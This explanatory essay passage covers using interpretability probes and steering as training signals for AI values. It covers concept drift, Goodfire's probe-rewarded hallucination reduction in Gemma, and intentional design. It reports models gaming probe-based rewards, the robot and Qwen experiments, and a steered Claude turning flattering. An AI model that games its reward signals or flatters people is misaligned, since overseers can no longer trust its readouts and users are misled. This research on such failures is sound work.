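These calculations assume that the readout keeps its meaning, but a system that continues to learn may change its concepts. Suppose someone invents an artificial companion that the father prefers to his walking group. The assistant's old concept of a good life was too vague to settle whether this counts as company. The assistant will settle the question somehow, and its developers may have no influence over the answer.

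Developers could keep correcting the concept with newly labelled examples. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as a dilemma. If developers keep updating from new labels, the AI will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer track what the developers intended, and Goodhart's law applies. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing and the earlier labels will no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but would mostly choose to keep updating, because human societies already work that way. Having an AI advise people before it deploys new technology would postpone some of these shifts but not prevent them all, since hard thinking about philosophy can change a concept even if the world has not changed.

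Concepts can also move within the network during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes this as perhaps the hardest problem for using interpretability in training, because the tools go out of date as the model learns. A direction that represented flourishing in March might represent something slightly different by June, after further training. Researchers would have to repeat their tests, including those on the weeks when the father's answers did not match his days.

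### What researchers have tried

Steering is the easiest way to make a concept affect a system's choices, but it has side effects. For example, Claude became more flattering when researchers steered it towards "happy" or "loving". Part of the problem is that a goal has to favour some plans over others, while steering applies the same push whatever plan the system is considering. If steering makes every plan seem full of flourishing, it gives the assistant no reason to prefer the choir to the television.

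Using the readout as a reward favours some outputs over others. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations (made-up false statements) in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The team, at Goodfire, started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as history, law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

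When the probes flag a claim as probably false, Gemma can stand by it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction. The reward in training was this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of how clear and relevant the response was.

The full system, which generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick one, reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Even without the training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping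 the probes running.

The model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

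Prasad and colleagues also tested selection directly by generating up to 256 responses to each hallucination and choosing among them by the probes' scores. The results kept improving as the number of responses rose, as they do in the benign case. At 256 responses, choosing by the probes' scores did nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing by Gemma's grades of its own responses, so Gemma's activations contained information about good corrections that its grades didn't reflect.

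The researchers computed the training rewards on a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes worked about as well on the trained model. They warn that the probes might not work as well after much heavier training. The monitoring caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and repeated corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the results, although the team checked samples by hand.

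Factual accuracy is also a much easier target than eudaimonia, because Gemini could look the facts up. A probe for eudaimonia would have to learn from someone's judgments about how well people's lives are going, and the family can't search the web to find out whether the father's life is going well.

Two other experiments show that a good readout can fail as a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in a student project at Stanford, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. A probe on its activations ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98 per cent of the time, but when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), some autoencoder features in a robot's control model were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing actions that scored highly on those features raised the scores a great deal,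 but the robot did not succeed more often. In general, training against a readout can make it less reliable.

Goodfire has a more ambitious aim, which it calls "intentional design". Researchers would examine what each training example would teach a model, then choose which of those lessons it should learn. In Goodfire's illustration, a model trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The update strengthens features for arithmetic, but also for pirate talk and for sentences that begin with "So". Simply removing the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model still learns pirate talk in another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms work, though so far only for fairly simple behaviour.

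Goodfire imagines a language model eventually supervising this process, using a written constitution to decide what the trained model should learn from each example. Suppose the family gives five stars to a week that included both the choir and the flattering chatbot. The supervisor would keep the lesson about booking choirs and discard the one about flattery. This would address a weakness of ratings, which don't by themselves show which part of the week earned the stars. But the supervisor would have to recognise the flattery in the update, so the method is limited by the quality of the tools for reading updates.

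Using interpretability in training also makes it unclear how to check the result, since developers had hoped to use interpretability as an independent test of a finished model. Goodfire suggests using faster tools, such as autoencoders, during training and keeping slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the final test. It describes this as hypothetical, and accepts that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts are limited in how much they can differ.
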